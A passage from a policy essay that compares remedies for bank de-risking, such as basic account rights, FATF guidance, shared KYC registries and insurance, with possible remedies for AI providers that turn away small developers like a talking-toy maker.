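*Directive 2014/92/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2014) gives everyone legally resident in the European Union a right to a basic payment account, including asylum seekers and people with no fixed address. The bank must open the account or refuse within ten business days of a complete application. It must refuse if opening the account would break anti-money-laundering rules. When it refuses, it must normally give the reason in writing and explain how to complain.

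According to the European Commission's *Informe de la Comisión en el que recopila datos específicos* (2025), people opened almost two million basic accounts in 2023, and banks refused 24,545 applications, or 1.2 percent. That rate understates refusals because more than half of the accounts were in Romania and Greece, whose figures include ordinary accounts. Without those two countries, the refusal rate is about 2.5 percent. It was 15.1 percent in France and 16.7 percent in Spain.

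In 2019, when Latvian banks were under heavy pressure over money laundering, they refused 118 applications and opened 66 accounts. By 2023 they refused fewer than 1 in 100 applications. Across the EU, money laundering and identity checks come first on the Commission's list of reasons for refusal. A right to an account doesn't remove banks' fear of the anti-money-laundering rules, because under the directive they must refuse an account when those rules require it.

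People also need to know that the right exists. Britain kept basic accounts after leaving the EU, but its financial regulator found in September 2024 that banks were poor at telling customers about them, according to TLT's *An update on the FCA's work in relation to account closures*.

The EU directive covers consumers, not businesses. Payment firms, such as money transfer operators, have a weaker right under a different directive. Its Article 36, *Access to accounts maintained with a credit institution*, entitles them to access to bank accounts on an "objective, non-discriminatory and proportionate basis". A bank that rejects a payment firm must give the regulator its reasons. The law firm Cooley noted that some in the market had expected this to force banks to serve remittance firms. The British regulator took a narrower view. It said banks could still turn down a particular firm because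 of its risks, but shouldn't exclude a whole category without looking at each firm.

This rule bans de-risking but doesn't require banks to serve anyone. It is hard to enforce, because a bank can still examine a remittance firm, find the usual risks and refuse it. Clifford Chance's *Impact of PSD3* (2026) lists tighter rules on access to payment accounts among the main changes in the new EU package, which suggests the first version didn't do enough.

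France goes further by letting a person or company that can't get a bank account ask the central bank to name a bank that must open one. Under the other rules, a firm can have a right to fair treatment from every bank and still end up with no account.

An AI version might give every lawful developer a basic API account, with a standard model and a low usage cap. The estate agents' firm would rarely need one, since the provider already wants its business. The account would help mainly if a compulsory manual check made harmless firms unprofitable to serve.

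The duty would amount to a subsidy for the toy maker. Under strict liability, the provider loses $3,700 a year on the full account. If the basic account allows a tenth of the traffic, the margin is $150, the automated check still costs $200, and the expected liability is $500, so the provider loses $550. Other customers would presumably pay for this through higher prices. That may be reasonable for a bank account, which people need to receive wages and pay rent, but it is harder to justify for a talking toy, particularly when its maker can use an open model.

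### Guidance from supervisors

Supervisors can also tell companies that they are being too cautious. In 2014 the FATF told banks to judge risks client by client instead of dropping whole classes. Under its "risk-based approach", banks should check risky clients closely and safe ones lightly. In October 2016 the FATF addressed one point that had confused banks, stating in its guidance on correspondent banking that they did not have to check the customers of the banks they served.

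The number of correspondent banking relationships kept falling. The guidance may have slowed the decline, but nobody can measure its effect because there is no group of similar banks that never received it. It didn't make a $40,000 review of a small bank any cheaper. Banks also knew that after a scandal, an examiner might be stricter than the guidance suggested.

The US Treasury's April 2023 strategy on de-risking named profitability as the main reason for dropping clients, and listed AML compliance among the costs that reduced profits. It recommended more consistent examinations and asked officials to look for ways to give charities and money transfer operators longer notice, but it placed no new duties on banks. The public series on correspondent links ends in 2022, so it can't show whether the recommendations helped.

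The FATF changed its standards in February 2025, asking countries to allow and encourage simpler checks where risks are low. That August, President Trump ordered American regulators to stop using reputational risk as a reason to press banks about their clients, and to look for accounts closed over politics, religion or lawful business. His order mostly addressed a different complaint from that of a small remittance firm whose account costs its bank too much to check.

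Guidance would probably be even weaker for AI than for banks. A bank supervisor who promises leniency often also decides whether to punish the bank. An AI regulator could announce that an automated check was enough for a firm that writes property listings, but a jury hearing an injury claim wouldn't have to agree. Providers could rely on the regulator's statement only if a legislature made it a safe harbour.

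### One customer file for many providers

A manual check costs the provider $2,000, which is too much to spend on one small firm. If several providers could use the same file, each might pay only part of the cost. Banks have tried this with shared "know your customer" registries. A client submits its documents once, somebody verifies them, and any participating bank can read them with the client's permission.

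SWIFT has a registry that many banks use to check each other. It suits correspondent banking because banks all over the world ask one another similar questions. Mexico's central bank developed a shared database of clients who send money abroad, and the World Bank cited it as an example of a possible answer to de-risking. It is hard to tell whether the database kept any correspondent bank from leaving.

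Other attempts at a registry failed. Singapore's banks and central bank dropped their plan for one in 2018 because it would have cost too much. Six large Nordic banks founded a joint company called Invidem in 2019 to collect customer files and closed it a few years later. One general difficulty is that a bank remains responsible for its own checks under AML rules, even when somebody else collected the documents. Since the bank may be punished if the file is wrong, it has a reason to check the file again, and may then pay for the registry on top of its own checks.

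AI providers could share identity checks fairly easily, because they would all be checking the same passport. The savings depend on how developers buy access. Suppose two providers split the $2,000 cost of checking the estate agents' firm equally. If the firm spends $3,000 with each, both earn $450 a year after expected harm. If it splits its present $3,000 bill equally between them, each earns a margin of $750, which doesn't cover its $1,000 share of the check. Sharing helps most when a firm changes providers or grows, and somebody would otherwise have to repeat the whole check.

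A verified identity does little for the toy maker, but a shared safety test could help. In the earlier example, a careful toy maker was worth $800 a year to a provider that could recognise it, but a single provider couldn't afford to spend more than $400 testing each applicant. If toy makers paid for their own tests and could show the results to any provider, the careful ones would have a good reason to take part, while the reckless ones would choose not to pay. A toy maker could still change its prompt after passing, so the certificate would have to apply to one version of the toy, and a provider would need software to detect changes.

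Sharing rejections and bans is riskier. Suppose there are 4 million honest developers and each provider wrongly rejects 1 in 1,000 of them, or 4,000. If the providers' mistakes are unrelated, almost all of those developers can go to a competitor, but if all the providers use one blacklist, the same 4,000 are shut out everywhere. Anthropic reversed 42,000 bans in the first half of 2026. If it had sent those bans to a common register before reversing them, some of the people affected could have lost access to every major model.

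British banks share fraud records through a database called Cifas. A fraud marker can stay there for up to six years, and people sometimes learn of it only when banks start turning them away. Whoever runs a similar register shared by AI providers should at least show developers what it holds about them, correct mistakes quickly and delete old entries. Recording facts, such as the use of a stolen card on a certain date, would also be safer than recording a verdict that the developer is dangerous. Another provider could then decide how much the fact mattered.

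### Insuring the rabbit

Suppose the toy maker buys insurance that pays 80 percent of the loss when a child is hurt. The provider's expected cost falls from $5,000 a year to $1,000. After that cost and the $200 automated check, the provider earns $300 from the toy maker, so it has a reason to keep the toy maker as a customer.

The toy maker now has the larger problem. Its insurer expects to pay out $4,000 a year, so a fair premium is $4,000, more than the $3,000 the firm pays for the model. If only 65 cents of each premium dollar go to claims, the premium rises to about $6,150. The firm would do better to pay the provider the $3,700 surcharge, if the provider offered it.

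Insurance has an advantage for the families, however, because it also covers losses the provider doesn't owe. If the provider owed only 20 percent of the losses from a $5 million accident, an insurer that covered the toy maker's share would pay the other $4 million. The child would get full compensation, and the provider would keep the toy maker as a customer.

Insurance also gives the toy maker a reason to make the rabbit safer, which a firm with $40,000 in the bank otherwise lacks. If the firm buys the $800 filter that halves accidents and the insurer notices, the fair premium falls from $4,000 to $2,000, and the firm saves $1,200 after the cost of the filter. If the insurer can't tell careful firms from reckless ones, it has to charge them all the average premium, and the careful ones may go without cover.

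Online retail is a better comparison here than banking, since banks generally couldn't insure themselves against AML fines. Amazon asks sellers who make more than $10,000 in a month to carry at least $1 million of liability insurance that also protects Amazon. AI providers could set a similar condition for risky products and exempt the smallest developers. But a $1 million policy would cover only a fifth of a $5 million accident, so the provider would still expect to pay $4,000 a year and would lose $2,700 on the toy maker.

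Small firms may also have trouble finding suitable insurance. The lawyers Gardner and Rubin warn in *A Guide to AI Risk Management and Insurance for Modern Companies* that ordinary business insurance wasn't designed for the risks of AI. Since January 2026, American insurers that use the industry's standard forms have been able to add an exclusion for injuries arising from generative AI. If a company sells a toy rabbit that talks using AI, an insurer that adds the exclusion might pay if a child chokes on the rabbit's plastic eye, but not if the rabbit tells her to swallow some tablets.

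In 2025 a start-up called Armilla began selling a specialist policy, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, that pays when an AI tool performs worse than it should. Such policies are mainly meant for businesses that lose money when their chatbots give customers wrong answers. A toy maker needs a policy that pays if a child is injured, and insurers have little accident data for pricing one.

A legislature could make such insurance compulsory for AI toys, as it is for cars. The advantage over putting all the liability on the provider is that the firm couldn't avoid the duty by moving to an open model. The insurer would then decide whether the firm could sell its rabbits. An insurer that specialised in toys might decide better than a provider with millions of customers, but if every insurer excluded generative AI, the law would in effect ban the toys.
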